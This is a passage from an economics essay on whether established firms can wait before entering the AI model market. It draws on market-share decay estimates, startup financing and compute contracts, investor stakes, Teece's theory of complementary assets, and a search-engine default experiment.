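*s*ᵢ = exp(θ*k*ᵢ) / Σ exp(θ*k*ₘ),

where the sum covers every version *m* on sale, including *i* itself. Dividing one version's share by another's removes the sum:

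*s*ᵢ / *s*ⱼ = exp(θ(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ)).

The study measures capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the models on sale differ, and estimates θ at 2.74. A version that is one standard deviation better than another has exp(2.74), or about 15.5, times the other's market share. If the weaker version has 2% of the market, the stronger one has about 31%. An advantage of half a standard deviation multiplies the share by about four.

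The capability of version *i* never changes, so its share falls only because the sum grows. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and differentiating it with respect to time gives

rate of decline = θ × Σ *s*ₘ*g*ₘ,

where the sum now leaves out *i*, and *g*ₘ is the speed at which alternative *m* improves. (An alternative here is best understood as a developer's range of models, which improves when the developer releases a new one.) In words, a version loses share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability times the growth in rivals' capability, with each rival counted in proportion to its share. If all the rivals improve at the same speed *g*, the rate is θ × (1 − *s*ᵢ) × *g*.

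The capability of the best model on sale grew by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version had 1.6% of the market. The predicted loss of share is therefore 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03, or about 2.78 log points a year. A loss of *x* log points leaves exp(−*x*) of the original amount, so a version that loses 2.78 log points keeps about 6% of its share after a year. In the study's separate calculation of who gained the lost share, the loss to other products is 2.56 log points, which leaves about 8%.

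The formula also applies to a developer that stops releasing models. If a market leader with a 27% share did so, it would at first lose share at a rate of about 2.07 log points a year. If that rate continued, it would lose seven eighths of its share in twelve months.

A late entrant with a weaker model could compete on price, but it would need a very large discount. The study's estimates of buyers' sensitivity to price range from 0.69 to about 2. With θ at 2.74, those estimates imply that a version one standard deviation behind would have to charge between a quarter and a fiftieth of the better version's price to match its share. The range is wide because developers seldom change the price of a version once it is on sale, which gives researchers few chances to see how buyers react.

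Test scores do not fully explain buyers' choices either. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60% on a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%. Claude was still more popular in both coding apps that Fradkin examined. Gemini had been out for less than three weeks, with limits on its use, so some buyers may not have had time to switch. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had a better reputation, a closer fit with particular coding tools, or strengths that the tests missed.

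### Programming, role-play and translation

Buyers need more capability for some tasks than for others. A coding agent's mistake can stop a program from running, while a clumsy sentence doesn't have to ruin a fictional character. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated buyers' sensitivity separately for twelve uses and compared the formula's predictions with what happened. The table converts three of their results into the time a frontier version takes to lose half its share of the tokens in each use.

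| Use | Part of classified tokens | Sensitivity to capability (θ) | Predicted time to lose half | Measured time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 3.0 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 2.2 | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | 1.8 | 22 weeks | no decline |

After a year at the measured rates, a frontier version would keep less than 2% of its share in programming and about 29% in role-play. Across all twelve uses, the measured rates were close to the predicted ones on average. The same was true for versions released after the period the study used to estimate sensitivity, though with a wide margin of error.

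Translation is the clear exception. Translators were still adopting frontier versions months after release, so the versions' average share rose during the year instead of falling. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens, compared with 0.2% in programming.

The 12-week headline figure therefore mostly describes programmers, who account for half of the classified use. A late entrant with a better coding model can expect buyers to try it almost at once, but translation buyers may be content with the models they have. Demirer and colleagues found that translation also relied on the least capable models of any use in late 2025, and that its buyers paid an average of $0.17 per million prompt tokens, so a more capable model has less to offer them.

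### Sales fade faster than capability

A company that develops a model gets a version to sell, along with data, methods, software and experience that it can use to build the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version loses 3.2 log points of value a year relative to the market, which leaves 4% of its value after one year. They estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses only 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, which leaves 50% to 61%.

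The slower rate comes from 47 cases where a new release improved a developer's position relative to the average of the five leading developers. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. The main estimate of the decline is 0.74 log points a year, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.42, so between 24% and 84% of the gain might remain after a year. Other definitions of a gain gave estimates of 0.47 and 0.67.

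This is an indirect measure of what a developer carries forward. It shows how long a good release improves a developer's standing on tests, and it includes the effect of any further releases during the year. It does not measure the value of the developer's data and methods.

Sales records also show that leading models are replaced faster than leading companies. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and that none of them had existed that February. Yet Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of the 116 weeks for which Zhang and colleagues compared developers. It stayed ahead by replacing its own models, releasing 8 of the 30 frontier versions that appeared in that period.

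The rapid turnover of versions helps a late entrant that has a competitive model. It does not have to overcome its rivals' accumulated sales, because the models that made most of those sales are no longer popular. Buyers also adopt new models quickly. The median frontier version became one of an app's ten most-used models a week after it reached the marketplace, and its share within the app peaked after about four weeks. In late August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap coding model that soon took substantial share from Google and Anthropic. But xAI was already an experienced developer and had released Grok 4 that July.

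A firm that has never trained a model is in a much weaker position. Its first version would lose share as quickly as anyone else's, and the firm would have little to build the next one from. By the study's estimate, a version with a 60% profit margin can repay its development cost only if its annualized revenue a month after launch is about 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. A first model that cost $300 million would therefore need annualized revenue of roughly $780 million to $930 million one month after launch. Established developers can spread the cost over several versions built from the same base, so no single version has to bring in as much.

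Waiting therefore hurts a firm that intends to train its own models more through the capability it fails to build than through the early sales it misses. The gap in capability may not be permanent. In *Disruptive Timing*, the late firm's disadvantage in learning never shrinks, but AI models' leads have shrunk by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, which halves a lead in 12 to 17 months. However, those leads shrank because experienced rivals kept releasing better models, and a firm that only waits does nothing to close the gap.

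### Buyers who use several models

A late entrant's task is easier if customers can try its model without giving up the one they already use. Fradkin found that two coding apps and two chat apps on OpenRouter each used models from different developers. But an app's usage figures combine the choices of many people, so they can look varied even if each person uses only one model.

Demirer and colleagues used company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for July 2023 to June 2025. The share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. But most of those companies still used a single model for more than 90% of their work, which suggests that they were mainly experimenting with the others.

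If so, a new developer may easily get a trial but struggle to get much business from it. A customer that gives one model nearly all its work might also move that work all at once, which could make a trial worth more than its small share of tokens suggests.

The Azure records can't show how often companies switch between leading developers. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a company that used two models may have been comparing two of OpenAI's. A company that used OpenAI's models on Azure and Google's models elsewhere would appear to use only OpenAI's.

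### Customers outside the marketplace

People who buy through OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT.

Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to change models more slowly, because they have to test a new one on their own work and adapt their software to it. The cost of switching matters less to a company that uses a model heavily. If switching costs $50,000, a company that saves $10,000 a week with a better model would recover the cost in five weeks, while one that saves $200 a week would need almost five years. A late entrant might therefore win the heaviest users first, even among large companies. There is some evidence that OpenRouter's buyers are slow to switch too. MIT FutureTech notes that older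 models often keep users after newer ones appear, and suggests that testing a replacement may cost more than the ease of switching implies.

In consumer apps, a version can lose its users even faster than on OpenRouter, because the developer often changes the default model on the day it releases a new one. But the developer keeps those users. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, people go on using ChatGPT. The speed at which versions replace one another therefore doesn't show how hard it is for a rival assistant to persuade people to change apps.

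## Whether startup funding and scarce computing power shorten the time to respond

A startup can grow quickly when customers readily change models, but it needs computing power before it can serve them. If it relied on its own sales, it would have to add that capacity gradually. Suppose it sells $100 million of software in its first year and doubles its sales every year by reinvesting its profit. It needs nearly seven years to reach $10 billion in annual sales, and an established firm can watch for several of those years before copying the product. If investors pay for enough computers, staff and free accounts to quadruple sales each year, the startup reaches $10 billion in a little over three years.

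Anthropic has grown faster than that. Its annualized revenue, which is recent sales extrapolated to a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). That growth took 19 months, while a company that doubled its sales every year would take six years to grow as much.

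### What the money bought

The table lists the largest funding round that OpenAI and Anthropic each raised in 2025, and their main rounds of 2026.

| Date | Company | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
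| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |

Anthropic clearly needed outside money at first. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A year later, the business could fund itself. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing. Tully (2026) calculated this figure in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for a planned public share sale.

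But most of the funding arrived after most of the growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by late October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. So it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, after counting the cash its business brought in. Alphabet spent more than that on capital projects in one quarter of 2024, so a shortage of money can't explain why established firms didn't respond sooner.

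Company accounts also cannot show how much of the growth the funding caused. Investors prefer startups that already look likely to succeed, so a startup with an unusually good model would attract both more money and more customers even if the money made little difference. A fair test would compare funded startups with similar ones that failed to raise money, but the unfunded ones seldom publish accounts. The accounts don't show how quickly an established firm would have responded to a slower rival, either.

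OpenAI and Anthropic are a useful but very small comparison. Anthropic had less funding and was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025," according to Epoch AI. Yet it overtook OpenAI in revenue the following spring while spending a quarter as much to train its models, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. Both companies had billions of dollars, however, so the comparison does not show how a startup with a tenth as much would have done.

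### Borrowing before the sales arrive

A startup can also obtain computing power without first raising the full cost from shareholders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to a construction program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualized revenue was under $9 billion.

About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, must cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.

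The interest rates give a rough estimate of what Broadcom's promise is worth. Lenders accepted 5.75% on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. That figure overstates the promise's value because the lenders at 5.75% are also repaid first.

A second group of loans, worth about $15.2 billion, pays for five data centers. Their developers will rent them to a company called Fluidstack, which will supply the computing capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

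These arrangements support the claim that startup funding gives incumbents less time to respond, since lenders paid for the equipment well before Anthropic had the sales to justify it. They also depended on Google and Broadcom, two established companies that profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. A startup whose growth didn't benefit a large supplier would have found it harder to borrow on these terms.

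### Startups' computing budgets and established firms' spending

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together, the two startups are spending at a rate of about $90 billion a year.

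Established firms are spending far more than the two startups. Analysts' average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The startups' computing budgets total about an eighth of the July forecast.

That comparison is rough. Startups mostly rent computers, and their rent covers a year's use, while capital spending buys machines that last for several years. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also rent some of the machines they buy to the startups, so some computing power appears in both totals.

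A startup can get more computing power from its early funding by renting than by building. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. (A data center's size is often given as the amount of power it can draw, in gigawatts.) With the upfront cost spread over five years, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, before interest and the owner's profit. A tenant that can pay somewhat more than that each year can use a data center it could not afford to build.

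An established firm also devotes only part of its total spending to frontier models, because the same chips run its other products and serve its cloud customers. OpenAI may have had slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates, although the ranges overlap. If so, funding had let a startup match the computing power of a laboratory owned by one of the world's richest companies.

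The established firms are now running short of spare cash themselves. Epoch AI calculated from company accounts that capital spending across Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while operating cash flow has grown by about 23% a year. If each company's trend continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around mid-2026 at Amazon, early 2027 at Alphabet, the third quarter of 2027 at Meta and the third quarter of 2028 at Microsoft. Epoch AI does not offer these dates as forecasts, because the extra computing power may bring in more cash.

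Capital spending can shrink the margin quickly. Amazon's operations generated $148.5 billion in cash in the year to March 2026, more than OpenAI raised in its largest round. But after capital spending, Amazon had only $1.2 billion left, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web.

A company in this position can still sell shares or borrow. On June 1, 2026, Alphabet priced a share sale of $84.75 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). That was more than Anthropic had raised a few days before. Investors are giving large sums to both startups and incumbents, so outside money gives startups less of an advantage over the largest technology firms than the argument for moving early implies. Startups have a much greater funding advantage over an ordinary bank or carmaker, whose shareholders may not tolerate years of losses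 on AI.

### What rivals can reserve

Rivals may have already ordered the chips and electricity that a well-funded latecomer needs. Anthropic has agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. For comparison, OpenAI's total data center capacity in 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

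Suitable data center sites are hard to replace quickly because a developer needs a large power connection, permits, electrical equipment and a construction team. Epoch AI found that Anthropic and Fluidstack saved time by working with several developers that had already assembled these. A latecomer could do the same only if some developers still had sites to offer.

Chips are scarce in a different way, because factories keep making more of them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Suppose factories produce 100 units of computing power this quarter, and rivals have signed contracts for 100 units in this and every later quarter. At that rate, factories will produce 200 units a quarter nine months from now, and a newcomer can buy the other half. To keep newcomers out, the rivals would have to double their orders every nine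 months.

Startup funding and scarce computing power may well shorten the time an established firm has to respond, because demand for computing power has been growing faster than supply. In a rough estimate that Epoch AI summarized in June 2026, the number of tokens the world's computers could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. A latecomer can therefore probably get some chips, but at a price that reflects this demand.

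Anthropic has paid more for computing power because it ordered some of it too late. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 47% from the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. This was partly because it had rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice. Such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

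Anthropic did not disclose how much more it paid for short-term capacity than the same capacity would have cost under a long contract. A premium of just 13% would equal the whole operating loss. The loss also included a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching donations, without which the company would have made a profit. The premium is the most direct evidence in the financial records that delay is expensive, but it concerns a delay in ordering computers, and Anthropic was hardly late to the market. An established firm that already owns data centers could enter later and still avoid the premium.

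Short contracts also carry the risk that the supplier will take its computers back. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either company will be able to end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX owns a competing AI developer, which might need the computers.

Companies can't reserve researchers as they can computing power, because researchers can resign. Startups try to keep them by granting shares over several years. When a startup's valuation rises, a rival has to offer more to replace the shares a researcher would give up by leaving. Anthropic can also afford high pay. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's revenue at about $14 million per employee, more than that of any large public technology company.

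Even so, a rich firm can build a team late. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Meta then offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival laboratories. Ten months after the Scale AI deal, it released Muse Spark, the model that nearly closed its gap with the leaders. Meta had already been training models for years, and its accounts don't show how much of the recovery came from the new staff and how much from the new data centers.

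Scarce computing power does the least harm to Google, which designs its own chips, and to Amazon and Microsoft, which own data centers that the startups rent. It does far more harm to a firm with neither its own chips nor its own data centers. A carmaker that decided in 2027 to train a frontier model would have to bid against all of them for the same chips and power connections.

### A stake in a startup as a hedge

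An established firm can also protect itself by owning part of a startup that threatens it. Suppose a firm pays $2 billion for 10% of a startup worth $20 billion. If the startup fails, the firm loses $2 billion but keeps its customers. If the startup grows to be worth $500 billion and destroys $80 billion of the firm's value, the stake is worth $50 billion, which offsets more than half of the damage.

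In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that, besides giving the cloud companies shares, some agreements gave them part of the startup's revenue or required the startup to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud service. The investors could also see technical and business information that outsiders could not. Staff warned that the partnerships might make it harder for the startups to change suppliers and might limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers.

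Later contracts have greatly expanded the supply side of these relationships. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion as they deliver computing capacity, even if it leaves that capacity idle. If Anthropic takes customers from Google's own AI models, Google still earns money from renting it computing capacity and gains as a shareholder.

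Hedging with a stake in an AI developer weakens the case for rushing, much as the chance to buy a patent after the race does in Salant's model. But delay can also make the stake more expensive. A tenth of Anthropic would have cost about $18 billion at its September 2025 valuation and $97 billion at its May 2026 valuation. A firm that waited those eight months would have paid more than five times as much, with less room for the price to rise.

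Owning a stake also does not give the investor the skill to build the technology, and it may not bring much influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of its shares with almost no voting rights. Such an investor can profit from the startup's success but cannot stop it from launching a competing product.

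Google, Amazon and Microsoft have helped fund startups that may compete with them, which has left other established firms less time to respond. A firm without a stake in one of these startups faces a competitor backed by the resources of some of its largest established rivals.

### Commitments that may outlast the customers

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September. About $213.8 billion of the total is uncertain because it depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or falls under contracts that one side can end, as Cape Fear Advisors noted.

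Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend on computing power. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that most of them pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. In June they had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments by offering lower prices.

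Anthropic spent almost three fifths of its third-quarter revenue on computing. If that cost stayed fixed and sales fell by two fifths, the company would have almost nothing left for staff or other costs. Because buyers leave old models quickly, Anthropic can pay bills that run to 2045 only if it keeps replacing its models with better ones.

Established firms have more profit to absorb a mistake, but they are also borrowing heavily. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to a Bank of England estimate in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their total exposure is just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, guarantees and promised purchases, according to Faisal's *Bank of England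 Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). Most of this exposure is money the companies have promised to pay, and none of it is a loss yet.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. Circular financing makes demand hard to judge. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a startup and the startup spends $8 billion of it on that company's computers, the cloud company reports $8 billion of sales funded by its own investment. A rival that treats those sales as proof of demand may build too many data centers.

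The Bank also suggests that heavy AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. That would make delay more expensive for a firm that has to borrow to enter, because earlier borrowers would have helped raise the rates it pays.

A collapse in AI spending would have the opposite effect. If Anthropic defaulted on its chip lease, for example, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold. An established firm that had waited might then buy equipment and hire researchers for much less than the early firms paid, if its own business was still healthy and it had enough experienced people to use them well.

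## Whether distribution and integration protect a late entrant

Cheap equipment and experienced staff are of little use to a late firm that cannot reach customers. Reaching customers is established firms' main strength, and the case for waiting depends on it. In 1986 the economist David Teece explained how a firm could use such an advantage to profit from someone else's invention.

### Teece's theory

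Teece argued that who profits from an innovation depends on how easily rivals can copy it and on who controls the complementary assets needed to sell it. Suppose a phone maker's customers would each pay $10 a month for a new assistant. If five startups can supply it and only the phone maker can reach the customers, the startups bid against one another for a place on the phone, and the phone maker keeps most of the $10. If only one startup can build the assistant and five phone makers want it, the startup keeps most of the money. If anyone can build and sell it, competition lowers the price and customers get most of the benefit.

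An asset such as distribution protects a late entrant only if it is scarce. A bakery needs delivery vans, but it can hire them from dozens of companies, so none of those companies can demand a share of its profit. By contrast, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin more than two decades after the patents on its formulation expired. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, attribute this to the two companies' brands, distribution and related assets. General Electric's defeat of EMI in CT scanners fits this explanation too.

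Teece's argument is reassuring for a late AI firm only if capable models stay easy to copy or rent and customers still need what the firm controls.

### Six assets that might matter in AI

Azoulay and colleagues apply the theory to generative AI, starting with how easily rivals can copy the technology. Patents give AI developers little protection, partly because Google's researchers published the design of the transformer. Developers can keep a model's trained parameters secret, and people learn much of the skill of training models on the job. Even so, Azoulay and colleagues expect neither patents nor secrecy to keep new firms out for long. In March 2023, for example, the parameters of Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct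 descendants.

People still flocked to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after the leak, which suggests that a model alone is not enough to attract users. Azoulay and colleagues name six complementary assets that could keep rivals out. The table's last column applies them to an established firm that enters late.

| Asset | How it could keep rivals out | Does a late established firm have it? |
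|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | In 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $10 billion at retail prices | Only if it owns data centers or reserved capacity early |
| Systems for running models and delivering them to users | By one informal estimate, running ChatGPT might have cost more each week than training GPT-4 did | Often, especially if it owns a browser or messaging app |
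| Safety and governance | Large firms can afford audits, and strict rules would add to their advantage | Often, if it is used to dealing with regulators |
| Benchmarks | Firms that help design the tests influence what counts as a good model | Seldom |
| Training data | Private data and licenses are expensive or impossible for others to get | Yes, if it may lawfully use what it has |
| Feedback from users | People's corrections improve the model, which attracts more people | No, the early leader has more |

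Azoulay and colleagues predict that a few firms will control the leading models and that startups will mostly build applications on top of them, as app developers do on phones. They add that technical progress may make some of the assets behind this control less valuable. The most important assets may also not exist yet, in which case companies founded after they wrote could end up in control.

The last row of the table weakens the case for waiting, because a firm gets feedback on an AI product only when people use it. Azoulay and colleagues think it is too early to say whether such feedback will give the leader a growing advantage. If it does, a firm with a billion email customers but few users of its assistant will be at a disadvantage.

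LM Arena ratings show that the number of developers near the frontier has grown so far. This is partly because the owners of scarce assets have rented them out. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, for example, sell Anthropic computing power that they could have kept for their own models. This is consistent with Teece's theory, in which the owner of an asset can profit without making the best product. But an asset protects a firm's own AI product only if the firm refuses to rent the asset to rivals.

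Azoulay and colleagues thought that the best hope of avoiding concentration might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away. Meta was then doing so, but they doubted it would last. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) notes that Meta released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable parameters. However, by August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, so late firms still had a model to build on after Meta's retreat.

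### Whether early leads last without help

A late firm needs less protection if the early firms' lead is fragile. Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied Suarez and Lanzolla's scheme to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They expected the market to grow quickly and thought the technology was advancing in occasional jumps. They argued that under those conditions an early lead lasts only if the leader keeps spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution.

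They also expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model for $100 million works out to $100 per user with a million users, but $10 per user with ten million. A late firm that can offer its model to many people at once would bring down its cost per user sooner than a startup could.

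Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a very different market in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, competition was fierce, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Yet OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, which they attributed to its having been first.

Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could still end up with one or two dominant firms. Many online platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before most competitors gave up. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, though the market is growing too. Korinek and Vipra also think that inertia makes users far harder to draw away from a dominant product.

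Vipra and Korinek expect that if AI systems begin to improve themselves, only firms that invest even more in research, production, marketing and distribution at the same time will gain a lasting lead. In that case, good distribution would not make up for weak research.

Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, are more optimistic about newcomers. They examined three forces that helped a few firms dominate search and social media, and found each of them weaker in generative AI:

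- **Network effects.** A person who uses a chatbot gains little when a friend joins.
- **Feedback from data.** Conversations are more complicated than clicks on search results, so it is harder to build a system that improves automatically from them.
- **Free products.** Running AI models is expensive, and most developers charge for the better ones, so a newcomer can compete on price.

Asoni and colleagues also surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025. Of the 281 who answered a question about models, 80% said their organization used more than one, and 38% said it used at least four. This suggests that companies are willing to try a late entrant's product. But only 0.5% of the people contacted completed the survey, and they came from the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital technology, so they were probably keener on AI than most. The number of models an organization uses also doesn't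 show how much it uses each one, and the Azure records suggest that a second model often gets little use.

Asoni and colleagues disclose that Farronato has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic and that the others have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on competition cases involving AI. They also say their conclusions might change if AI products come to rely more on users' personal data.

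Their point about prices may not hold once established firms enter. If a company adds an assistant to software people already pay for, at no extra charge, newcomers again face a rival they can't undercut.

### An experiment with default settings

The best evidence on the value of distribution comes from search engines. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 US desktop computer users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments. The table shows the results for those who had been using Google.

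| Treatment | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Changed default | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and two months later Bing still had a 46% share among them |
| Paid trial | Offered most people $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 58% of those offered $10 switched, and 33% of these kept Bing |

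Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference, because most of them thought they preferred Google. Changing the default to Bing had a lasting effect for two reasons. Of those who still used Bing at the end, 42% had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to, and 38% had found that they preferred it.

The people who changed their minds are especially relevant to a late entrant. A firm whose early AI products were poor may keep a bad reputation long after it has caught up. Getting people to try the new version lets them see the improvement, which an advertisement might not convince them of.

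Allcott and colleagues then used their results to simulate the whole US desktop market. Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone were attentive and well informed, and to about 50% if Bing were the default on every browser. By this estimate, being the default everywhere would give Bing roughly 26 percentage points more of the market than its quality justifies. It would also leave people worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many would be using a search engine they liked less.

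This allows a rough comparison with *Disruptive Timing*, in which an incumbent that switched late kept about 2% of the market and needed an advantage of 3.8 to restore an even split. On the same kind of scale, moving from an 11% share to 50% takes an advantage of ln(0.89/0.11), or about 2.1. That advantage would raise the late incumbent's share from about 2% to roughly 15%. The exact figure means little, because the two products are different and much of the default effect comes from inattention. But the comparison suggests that even a very strong default makes up for only part of a long delay.

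Defaults may also protect a firm whose product is slightly worse. For some participants in the paid trial, the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results. People noticed the drop in quality, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance, though a fall of as much as 9 points would also fit the data. People may be less forgiving of an AI assistant, because a mistake such as booking the wrong flight does more damage than poor search results, which they can scroll past.

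Other participants were offered money to use Bing for two weeks. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31%, and $25 raised it to 74%. Many people hardly cared which search engine they used, but about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even when the offer was $25.

The experiment covered only desktop browsers. Allcott and colleagues note that switching may be harder on phones, so the protection there could be stronger.

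### What integration adds

A preinstalled assistant saves phone owners the trouble of finding one. This is the easiest advantage for a rival to overcome, since installing another app takes about a minute. ChatGPT became very popular without being preinstalled on phones.

Access to personal data can make an assistant more useful from the first day. If someone asks when to leave for the airport, an assistant that can read their email and see their location can answer without asking which flight they are on. Azoulay and colleagues expect the owners of browsers and messaging apps to use location and browsing history in this way. But an independent assistant also learns about people from what they tell it, and cep's *Competition in Generative AI* warns that this data could lock users in. Ten years of stored email therefore gives a late firm less of an advantage when the user has already confided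 in another company's chatbot for three years.

A firm that bundles its products can keep customers from switching to a better competitor. Suppose an office software company includes an assistant worth $15 a month to each employee at no extra charge. A startup's assistant is worth $30 and costs $20. A company with no assistant would buy the startup's, but a company that already has the free one would gain only $15 by replacing it, so it won't pay $20. Vipra and Korinek add that buying everything from one supplier saves customers the effort of searching, and that bundling makes entry more expensive for new firms.

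The ability to act inside other apps may be the advantage that rivals find hardest to match. An assistant that orders a taxi and texts a friend the arrival time needs permission to control both the taxi app and the messaging app. On a phone, the maker of the operating system largely decides which assistants can get that permission. Users can install a rival's assistant, but can't give it permissions that the system doesn't offer. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) argues that customers are most likely to get locked in, and rivals shut out, in markets for products that use AI models, particularly on phones.

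Different incumbents have different advantages. A bank has financial records and a trusted app, but it can't control other apps on its customers' phones. An office software company can add AI to its customers' existing bills but may know nothing about its users' private lives. A firm that decides to wait because "incumbents have distribution" should check which of these advantages it has.

### When customers go around the incumbent

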